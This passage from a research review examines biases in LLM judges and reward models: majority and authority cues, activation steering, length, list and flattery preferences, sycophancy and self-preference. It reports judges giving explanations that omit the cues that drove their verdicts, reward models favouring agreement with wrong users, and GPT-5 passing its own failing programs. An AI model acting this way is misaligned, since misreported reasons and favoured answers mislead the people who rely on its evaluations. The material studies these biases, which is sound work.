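| Majority of reviewers ("92% of reviewers found this helpful") | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social group (unfavourable: "provided by an extremist") | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Revision ("carefully revised and professionally refined") | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Source (the answer begins "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:") | +0.01 | −0.38 |

Adding a note that most reviewers disliked an answer lowered its score by more than 1.5 points. A note that most reviewers liked the answer also lowered its score, on all nine benchmarks. Adding academic citations barely changed the score on average (+0.02).

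All seven judges reacted more to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered their average scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 (Qwen3-14B), while favourable cues raised them by at most 0.24, excluding the two kinds of favourable note that backfired. The researchers call this "an evaluator-side analog of negativity bias", the human tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news. The pattern persisted when a stricter prompt brought the average down from about 8.5 to 5.5, so a lack of room for good scores to rise doesn't fully explain it.

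The comparison with negativity bias assumes that the good and bad news are equally strong, but it is hard to think of a compliment as strong as "extremist" is as an insult. More importantly, negativity bias predicts that praise will help less than criticism hurts. It doesn't predict that praise will do harm, but the favourable majority note did. Readers of online reviews might also have a good reason to give criticism more weight. Glowing reviews are common and easy to produce, so a report that 87% of readers found something unhelpful is more informative. Llama may have learned a similar pattern, but the experiment doesn't test this.

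### What steering a judge shows

The study also looked inside three of the judges. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded these at the last token of the prompt, once for an answer with a cue and once for the same answer without it. They kept pairs in which the cue had clearly moved the score, with a threshold of two points, and summarised the differences between the two recordings as a direction, v. They could then change the activations, h, at one layer while the judge was working:

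new h = h + α × v

A positive α pushes a clean answer's activations in the direction the cue would have moved them, and a negative α pushes the activations of an answer with a cue back. In tests on three kinds of unfavourable cue, a positive α lowered the score as if the cue had been present, and a negative α brought it back close to its original level. At least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores, so the judge hadn't just broken down.

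Almost any large disturbance might change a score, so the researchers also pushed the activations equally far in random directions. The effect was at least ten times smaller. They then used the direction for one cue on a judgment involving another. This had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. The cues therefore seem to work through directions that partly overlap. The overlap could be a general mechanism for conformity, or it could be a tendency to give low scores, since the researchers had selected cases in which the score fell.

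They claim only that moving the activations along this direction is enough to change the score. The judge may ordinarily reach a biased score by other routes as well. Finding the direction also doesn't explain why the judge reacts to the cue. A judge that sensibly took bad reviews as evidence would need some internal representation of them too, and changing that representation would change its scores.

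A classifier using the judge's activations could distinguish answers with unfavourable cues from clean ones almost perfectly (0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), including cases where the judge's score hadn't changed. Predicting whether the judge would lower its score was harder. On three benchmarks not used in training, a simple predictor reached 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. Such a predictor could help flag doubtful scores even if nobody can name the bias.

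### Why the studies disagree

An identically worded appeal to a majority or authority can help an answer in one study and hurt it in another. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in where the appeal appears and in the judge's task.

| Cue | Where it stood | Judge's task | Effect on the answer it supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90% of people believe option A is better" | After both answers | Choose one of two | Often a large gain, but little in 2026 language-model judges | Wang and colleagues; Lukassen and colleagues |
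| A professor says that an option is correct | Outside the options | Choose one of ten | A gain | Wang and colleagues |
| A fake citation | Inside the answer | Choose one of two | A loss in most judges | Lukassen and colleagues |
| "92% of reviewers found this helpful" | Attached to the answer | Score one answer | A small loss | *Inside the Unfair Judge* |
| "Carefully revised and professionally refined" | Attached to the answer | Score one answer | A gain | *Inside the Unfair Judge* |

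No study here tested the same sentence both outside the answers and attached to one, so the following explanation is inference. A statement outside the answers appears to come from the person who wrote the prompt. The judge could take it as evidence about the answers or as a hint about which verdict the user wants. Models that have learned to do what the user asks might follow such a hint without having any tendency to conform. A statement attached to an answer can look like self-promotion, and a reader might well distrust an essay that ends by reporting how many people enjoyed it.

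This would explain why outside endorsements helped while citations and favourable reviews did not. It doesn't explain the note about revision, which is also self-promotion and raised Llama's score by more than three quarters of a point. Perhaps Llama associates revision with quality and precise percentages with dubious claims, but that is a guess made to fit one result. The tasks also differ. A judge choosing between answers can use "Option A is better" almost directly as its verdict, but a judge scoring from 1 to 10 would have to convert "92% of reviewers found this helpful" into a score. A proper test would put the same sentence inside and outside the answer, with the same judges, in both tasks.

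### When is following a majority a mistake?

Suppose that a judge's own reading makes answer A 80% likely to be better, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then learns that nine out of ten people preferred B. If each person had a 60% chance of recognising the better answer and they decided independently, this vote favours B by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(9 − 1) ≈ 25.6

The combined odds are 25.6 to 4 in favour of B, a probability of about 86%, so the judge should change its mind. But if eight of the nine had copied the ninth, the vote would count as one against one, and the judge should stay with A. The right response depends on how many people voted, how accurate they were and whether they thought for themselves, and the phrase "90% of people" leaves out all of this information.

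These experiments used an invented claim, which in the pairwise tests always supported the worse answer. A judge that knew this should have voted against the majority every time, but one that believed the claim may have reasoned correctly from a false premise. Instructions also matter. CALM's prompt lists several things to ignore, such as the order of the answers, but other people's opinions aren't among them.

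A majority's opinion could also be more relevant to some tasks than to others. In a preference set, the "right" answer is the one that a labeller preferred, so what most people prefer is strong evidence of it. What most people believe about a chemistry problem is weaker evidence, because the solution doesn't depend on their opinion. This may partly explain, without assuming social pressure, why false majorities reduced accuracy more on preference sets.

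Following a majority is a clearer mistake when the user wants an independent verdict, for instance to combine with other judges' verdicts, or when the judge ignores signs that the claim is worthless. Researchers could test for this by varying the number of voters, adding a dissenting group or stating that the votes were random. A judge that weighs evidence should respond to all three changes. Models may not, since those in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment almost ignored sample size.

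### Cues that judges follow but don't mention

R1's written reasoning mentioned the majority, but judges' explanations often omit the cues that affect their choices. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, in *The Silent Judge*, labelled answers with an invented origin and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between them. Both judges preferred answers attributed to experts over those attributed to other people, human answers over a language model's, and a language model's over those of unknown origin. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels and instead praised the content.

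*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. It measured how much more often a judge chose an answer when the labels favoured it than when the experimenters swapped them. When GPT-4o judged factual explanations, an "expert" label gave an answer an 18-point advantage over an "unknown" one, compared with 7 points for a plain "human" label. When Gemma 3 27B judged short stories, it favoured those labelled as human-written over those labelled as written by a language model by 45 points, but it mentioned the label in only 1.5% of the explanations of its verdicts.

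Judges also mentioned cues that had little net effect on their choices. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma did so in 25%, yet the label produced net shifts of only 3 points and 0 points, respectively, in their choices. Shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. How often a judge mentioned a cue could also differ between tasks even when the cue's effect was similar. Qwen mentioned the answers' supposed dates in 57% of its explanations of factual verdicts and 5% of those about stories, although the dates moved its verdicts by about 30 points in both. Whether an explanation mentions a cue is therefore poor evidence of whether the cue affected the verdict.

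In people, this would resemble rationalisation, or inventing respectable reasons for a choice made on other grounds. For these judges, the prompt format offers a more mundane explanation. The prompt asked for the chosen answer first and a brief reason second, and a language model writes its output in order. If a judge followed this format without reasoning beforehand, it gave its verdict before writing the reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. Asking for a brief reason why one answer is better also encourages a judge to comment on that answer's merits rather than describe everything that affected its choice.

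Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, examined how explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. Five small open models compared two paraphrases of one summary, with true labels, swapped labels, a badge that looked credible but carried no information, or no labels. They report that the explanations changed substantially, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to believe, because it would make explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries less alike than unrelated texts, which would typically score around 0.5 on their formula, (1 − similarity) / 2.

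Tapwal and colleagues' evidence that labels moved the verdicts is also weaker than it looks. With the plain prompt, all the net movement was towards the summary favoured by the label when the labels were true, but almost none was when they were swapped. A judge that followed labels should have followed the swapped ones too. When the researchers revealed the true labels after a first verdict, the models reversed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. But the summaries were nearly equivalent, and telling the models about a correction may itself have suggested that a different verdict was wanted. The researchers tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals.

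Reasoning that comes before a verdict, like R1's, is better evidence than an explanation added afterwards, because the verdict can depend on it. But it may not be a faithful record. Wang and colleagues found that phrases that only imitate deliberation can shift a judge's choice. To test whether the remark about the 90% contributed to R1's verdict, a researcher could delete it from the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still chose the majority's answer.

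## Do judges like long, polished and flattering answers because people do?

Experimenters have to add a false majority or an expert's name to a prompt, but every answer in a preference dataset already has a length, a layout and a tone. A reward model can therefore learn any connection between these features and winning. People may be one source of that connection, because they use such cues too. In 1985 the psychologists Wendy Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Preisler reported that longer messages were more persuasive to people who could recall little about the topic. But a reward model could come to prefer long answers or tidy lists without using any such shortcut.

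### How a mild preference becomes a rule

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public preference dataset used to train many reward models. When only one answer in a pair was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. To match that rate under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that scored answers only on whether they were lists would have to give lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points.

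If the model chose at random with the probabilities its scores imply, it would pick the list 65.5% of the time, as the labellers did. But developers normally take the answer with the higher score, which is always the list when the answers are otherwise equal. The choices therefore don't reflect the labellers' disagreement, even though about a third of the labels favoured the other answer.

Real answers also differ in other ways. If those differences add a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero to the score gap, the list wins about 74% of the time when the standard deviation is one point and about 90% when it is half a point.

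Most of the labels behind the 65.5% came from models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe it as the choice of human annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that an earlier reward model labelled about 73% of the original 82,000 pairs, GPT-4 10%, and people 17%. The study's reward models were trained on a version that leaves out about 5,000 of the model-labelled pairs, which hardly changes the proportions. So the preference for lists may have come from people, from the earlier reward model, or from both.

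Using one reward model to label data for another can also strengthen a preference. In the example with a standard deviation of one point, the first model would choose the list in 74% of mixed pairs. A second model trained on those choices would learn a bonus of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, instead of 0.64.

### Five features compared with people's choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared these two versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. For vagueness, which they tested mainly with questions about language-technology research, they cast the votes themselves.

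The judges were four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three prompted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases (the study's "miscalibration rate"). The features' average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The results differed widely between features.

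| Feature added to the answer | How often people chose it | How often the reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |

The preference for lists fits the inheritance explanation best. People shared it, the training labels contained it, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of these pairs. But that low figure doesn't show that the models can distinguish suitable lists from unsuitable ones, because two judges that each independently chose the list 89.5% of the time would disagree in only about 19% of pairs (2 × 0.895 × 0.105).

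The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, whereas people clearly preferred plain language, and the miscalibration rate for jargon was over 50%. In the training data, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of mixed pairs, which corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18. Perhaps good answers to technical questions tend to contain technical terms, in which case the bonus wouldn't reflect a human taste for jargon.

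Vagueness also had a miscalibration rate above 50%, but the training data don't explain this as simply. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that vagueness and length had about the same correlations with the training labels as with people's votes in the experiment. People mostly chose the shorter and more specific answers, so the labels would not obviously have taught the reward models to prefer longer or vaguer ones.

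Another feature of the vague answers could explain the preference. In the study's published example, the specific answer is written in ordinary paragraphs, while the vague one covers many topics in short, labelled points. A reward model that favours lists might choose the vague answer for its format alone. The rewriting prompt also asked for broader coverage, which a judge could reasonably value. So the test may not have isolated vagueness, and it doesn't settle where the preference came from.

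People's votes are also an unreliable standard for individual pairs. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people tossing coins would score

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%

The actual scores were 86% for vagueness, 81% for structure, 77% for jargon, 74% for flattery and 72% for length. Raters could also declare a tie, which slightly lowers the score expected by chance. Even so, raters agreed about individual flattery and length pairs barely more than they would have by chance, so their overall preference for shorter answers is more informative than their verdict on any one pair.

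### Flattery addressed to someone else

The prompted judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models didn't show this excess, so the Skywork labels probably aren't its source. The three prompted judges are commercial models whose developers don't publish their training data, and the experiment can't show where they got the preference.

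The human figure of 50% came from people reading replies to someone else, and people respond differently when the reply concerns them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

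More flattery doesn't always make people rate an assistant higher. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users rated a more objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but rated deliberately flattering versions no better. The ordinary assistant already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, which may be why more flattery didn't raise ratings.

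An AI judge reads the flattery as an outsider, because it is addressed to the user. Even if the judge shared the human weakness for being flattered, it should have been roughly neutral here. Inheritance is more plausible if the judge learned from labels given by the people who had asked the questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that such labels produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent raters. They also point out that a rater who shares the user's mistake may choose the agreeing answer because it seems true. The label would then favour agreement even though the rater had no fondness for flattery.

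Preference data don't consistently favor agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared three datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model might therefore reasonably learn to reward agreement with users who are right, but then generalize this to users who are wrong.

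How often labellers choose agreeing answers is not enough to predict whether a reward model will favour them. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the labellers' preferences exactly, the average reward for agreeing answers minus that for correcting answers has the same sign as the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer with 60% probability in nine pairs and 2% probability in a tenth. The log-odds are about +0.41 nine times and −3.89 once, averaging about −0.02. The reward model would score corrections slightly higher on average, even though agreement wins 54% of the comparisons.

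Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used only questions that a reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. These error rates are serious, but for most of the models and questions, the correcting answers still scored higher.

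### A length bias that changes direction

A preference for longer answers is not necessarily a bias, since longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But repeating an answer three times or padding it with unrelated details made it less likely to win. GPT-4 seems to have rewarded length only to the extent that it added information.

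Their theory treats quality as the sum of information and "desirability", which includes accuracy and consistency. This makes it hard to refute, because any loss by a long answer can be explained by low desirability. Still, the experiment with repeated text is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply choosing the longest answer.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers can be made much longer without becoming less correct. They compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise answer of about 171 words and a wordy one of about 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer much more often when it was wordy, while several newer models preferred it less often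 when it was wordy. The newer models had learned from data their developers selected to remove a preference for length.

This reversal fits the artifact explanation well, because a learned weight can change sign when the data change, while a shortcut that equates length with quality should not turn into a penalty for length. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the older model also has a different architecture and the researchers didn't retrain it on the newer data.

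Judges released in the same period can also differ. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared how people and four AI judges chose between answers to scientific questions. The comparisons came from two datasets, SciArena (12,249) and ResearchQA (169). The researchers estimated how each feature of an answer was related to winning while holding several others constant, including citations and the amount of content missing from the rival answer. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its length relative to its rival's rose by one standard deviation.

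| Who chose | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 | No significant effect |

Skywork-Critic is a close relative of the Llama judge, but its developers trained it specifically to compare answers. Its lack of a length effect suggests that language models don't inevitably prefer longer answers. The other three judges could still share a tendency that Skywork's training removed. The effect in those three also makes it harder to attribute length bias entirely to the information in longer answers, although the study measures unique content only approximately.

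In SciArena, three judges favored longer answers more strongly than people did, but in ResearchQA, people favored them more strongly than any judge did. Every ResearchQA comparison involved the same two models, so the apparent preference for length may partly be a preference for one model's answers. All these results are correlations, and neither dataset establishes a single human preference for length that judges either share or exaggerate.

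The judges also only partly matched people in how they responded to citations, another sign of a polished answer. All four judges and the people in SciArena favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but the effect was stronger in the judges (5 to 7 points, against 2 for people). More citations lowered an answer's chances by 4 points with people and 13 with Skywork, but had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. In ResearchQA, people penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, but none of the judges clearly did.

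Changing the publication years or scrambling the titles in the reference lists did lower an answer's chances with the judges, though, by 6 to 20 points. Random wrong years from the past lowered them more than impossible future years did, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a reader checking for obvious errors. Unlike the judges, people could open the cited sources, so their different reactions to citations don't necessarily come from different tastes.

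### Retraining on altered pairs

If preference data cause a bias, adding pairs with the opposite pattern should weaken it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with counterfactual data augmentation. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They kept the original preference, so the feature now appeared only in the rejected answer. They further trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features.

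The model with only a list bonus illustrates the effect of these pairs. In 1,000 mixed pairs with the original preference, the list wins 655 times and loses 345 times. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses brings the bonus to ln(655/655), or zero. Adding 750 instead would bring it to ln(655/1,095), about −0.51, and the model would favor the answer without a list when the two were otherwise equal. Real training doesn't combine old and new examples this neatly, but the calculation shows that the same method can remove a bias or reverse it, depending on how many pairs are added.

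The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The results varied by feature.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
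| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points |
| Structure | −10.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Flattery | −7.9 points | +3.8 points |

Only the reductions in miscalibration for vagueness and jargon were statistically significant. For structure and flattery, the models had started out choosing the feature no more often than people did, so making them choose it less often was unlikely to help.

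The large changes after so few examples are evidence against a fixed shortcut that doesn't depend on the labels. They don't prove that the original labels caused each bias, because further training can suppress a tendency whatever its source. Training a reward model from scratch on data without the correlation would be a better test of the cause.

### Why so much disagreement remains

Counterfactual pairs can make a judge choose long answers about as often as people do without teaching it which long answers people like. Let m be the rate at which a judge chooses the longer answer and h the rate at which people do. If the two choose independently, they disagree at the rate

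m × (1 − h) + h × (1 − m)

Before the retraining, m was 0.601 and h was 0.337, which gives an expected disagreement of 53%. Afterwards m was about 0.449, which gives 48%. The change in the judge's rate alone would lower disagreement by about 5 points, and the actual reduction was 3.4. The same calculation for jargon predicts a reduction of 15 points, and the measured reduction was 17. So nearly all the improvement on these two features could have come from the judge choosing them less often. Even a judge that chose long answers as often as people do, but picked them at random, would disagree with people in 45% of pairs.

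The way the researchers constructed the pairs may also limit what the models learn. In Bradley-Terry training, the strength of each correction is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(lead), where the lead is the preferred answer's current score minus the other answer's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, but only about 0.05 when the lead is three points. The model therefore learns little about jargon from a pair if one answer was already much worse before GPT-4o added jargon to it. Pairing the same answer with and without the feature would isolate its effect better, but if the version with the feature always lost, the model would learn to avoid the feature even where it helps.

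Correcting a judge's bias towards one feature can also affect its other biases. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people describing personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged these people to be at fault. After allowing for differences between models and prompts, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalising length could favour flattery. They also found that training a model on a reward with a length penalty can make it more overconfident.

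A preference for flattery is especially hard to remove from a judge because agreeing with the user is often correct. Fein and colleagues tried to correct reward models by removing the direction in the models' activations associated with a feature, such as length. This greatly reduced the length bias with little loss of general accuracy. When they tried it on agreement with the user, it could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or causing other problems. The correction needs to depend on whether the user is right, so the judge has to assess the user's claim as well as recognise agreement.

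## Is a judge's preference for its own answers a form of vanity?

Some judges favour answers they wrote themselves. If those answers are no better than the ones they reject, this is self-preference, which the early studies called self-enhancement or egocentric bias. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) used a harsher name, and its subtitle referred to ego inflating scores. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeats "narcissistic" and "ego-driven" and adds a category of "Machiavellian judges".

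In the study, a model counts as Machiavellian if it favours its own answers by a set margin and can pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. The term is meant to reflect strategic behaviour, but the study didn't test for strategy. Gemma 3 27B got 81 of 100 such pairs right and was labelled Machiavellian. Gemma 3 12B favoured its own answers slightly more but got 78 right, so it was labelled an "incompetent randomizer".

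People who are vain about their work know it is theirs and want it to look good. A teacher who gives a high mark to an anonymous essay, without realising that they wrote it years ago, isn't vain. The essay probably just suits their taste. Describing a judge's preference for its own answers with a human term like vanity therefore implies that the judge can identify those answers and favours them because they are its own.

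### Rival explanations

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that self-preference was stronger in models that were better at identifying their own text, which was early evidence that recognition plays a part. Vanity requires recognition, but a judge could recognize its own text and favor it without caring about its image.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first posted in 2024, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity:

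perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and a probability of 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4. Models write by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, so they usually have low perplexity on their own answers.

It is also possible that the judge's answers are better, or that the judge can't tell which answer is better and the measure counts its mistakes as favouritism.

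| Explanation | Another model's low-perplexity text | A false label on the same text | A paraphrase of the judge's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | No advantage, unless the judge mistakes it for its own | The preference follows the label, if the judge believes it | The preference weakens if the judge no longer recognises the answer |
| Familiarity | The same advantage as the judge's own text | Little or no effect | The preference weakens if perplexity rises |
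| Quality | No advantage beyond its quality | No effect | No effect if quality stays the same |

Putting a false author label on an answer can separate a judge's recognition of its own writing from its familiarity with the text, because the label changes the supposed author but not the answer. It is harder to separate them by paraphrasing the answer, which may reduce both.

### Better answers or a biased judge?

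Wataoka and colleagues tested eight early judges on conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. GPT-4's self-preference score was the difference between these two rates, 0.52.

An unbiased judge could also score highly on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's answers are better in 90% of pairs, and that people and the judge each identify the better answer 85% of the time, independently. When people prefer the other answer, they are often wrong, so the judge would agree with them only 42% of the time, compared with 84% when they prefer GPT-4's answer. Its score, the difference between these two rates, would be 0.42 without any favouritism.

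*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with those of three reference models, which stood in for true quality. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over a Llama model's 52.3% of the time, but the reference models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen showed no self-preference by this measure. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference models did. Incompetence could still explain that gap. If the reference models chose its answers 5% of the time, a judge that picked at random would choose them 50% of the time, a gap of 45 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Dani Roytburg and colleagues that judges' uncertainty about quality accounts for roughly 90% of measured self-preference.

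Yang and colleagues tried to remove quality differences by using pairs of answers that two reference judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They tested 20 models on 100 questions. For each model, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored +0.307 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229. If vanity explains LongCat's score, something like modesty has to explain Claude's, and neither label helps predict which models will favour their own answers.

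The subtraction also doesn't remove the effect of a judge's taste in style. Either answer in a pair from other models could be the designated one, so the baseline averages half the rate at which the judge chooses consistently, whatever style the judge likes. If LongCat writes in a style that every judge likes, it will get a positive score even if it treats its own answers exactly as the other judges do.

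The solution is to compare how different judges treat the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters*, using judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families to make 9,312 comparisons on 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from another model in its family. An answer earned 1 point if it won in both presentation orders and half a point if the winner changed with the order.

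The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers a bonus of 0.076 over the scores from the other three judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620, compared with 0.544 from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, compared with 0.421. Comparing each judge's scores across families would suggest that only the Qwen judge was biased, because it gave the other families' answers 0.460, while the Yi judge gave them 0.501. A judge can thus favour its family while choosing that family's answers less than half the time. The average bonus for the four families was 6.7 percentage points, and controlling for blind human preferences on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect.

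### When a program can check the answer

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks in which software could determine the correct verdict. Twelve models served as both writers and judges. They judged one criterion at a time, such as whether a text avoided commas or whether a program would pass a particular test. The material included 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench with 5,685 tests. Pombal and colleagues calculated

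ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures it passes

GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 128 of the 337 tests they had failed, or 38%. Its average rate for programs by unrelated models was 1.9%, so the ratio of the first rate to the second was about 20. The other judges' ratios ranged from 0.83 to 5.97. On IFEval, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few clearly differed from 1.

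Better programmers tend to make subtler mistakes, which would raise GPT-5's ratio without any bias. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one capable rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own program.

That comparison leaves open another explanation, which they didn't test. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and a model that overlooked a bug when writing a program may overlook it again when checking it. gpt-oss-120b, a model from the same developer as GPT-5, was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 8.95) than towards its own (5.97). Shared blind spots fit this result better than vanity does, though GPT-5's bugs may also be harder to spot.

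### How much is familiarity?

In the early experiments, judges tended to choose answers with lower perplexity, and four of six did so more strongly than people. When Wataoka and colleagues compared answers with the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own about as often as other models' answers. This suggested that self-preference was really a preference for familiar text. But they couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

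Familiarity also seems to matter when judges favor answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that these answers had a typical perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. Belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before they adjusted for perplexity and by about 12% afterwards, which was still statistically significant. They rightly don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since similar training could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred.

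Pombal and colleagues tested the idea on nine open-weight judges. They recalculated the ratio for the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity under each judge. If familiarity explained everything, the ratio should have been about 1. It was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61, and 0.94 on IFEval. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations where the reference was a majority vote of five models.

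So something besides familiarity seems to matter for code, but the evidence is weak elsewhere. Even for code, the comparison may not have fully equalised perplexity. A quarter of all answers is a broad group, and the judges' own answers, which rarely fell outside it, may have been concentrated at its most familiar end.

A cleaner test would use text that no judge wrote. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had judges choose between exam answers in English and in other languages. In the English and Chinese comparisons by one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, preference correlated with relative perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was Chinese. Familiar text may therefore have a modest advantage, whoever wrote it. Some of that advantage could come from knowledge,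 because a model that knows the answer to an exam question will find the correct answer less surprising.

### Does the judge react to being the author?

Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and unclear on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). These results fit the recognition explanation, but a judge may be more likely to claim a program that looks correct to it. Overlooking a bug would then lead the judge both to pass the program and to claim it.

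Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the labels. They also removed differences in writing style by using ready-made sentences. Ten models each chose 20 sentences from a list of 200 as the basis for a story, and did this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same models then each scored all 300 selections three times without labels, on seven-point scales, for 9,000 evaluations in total.

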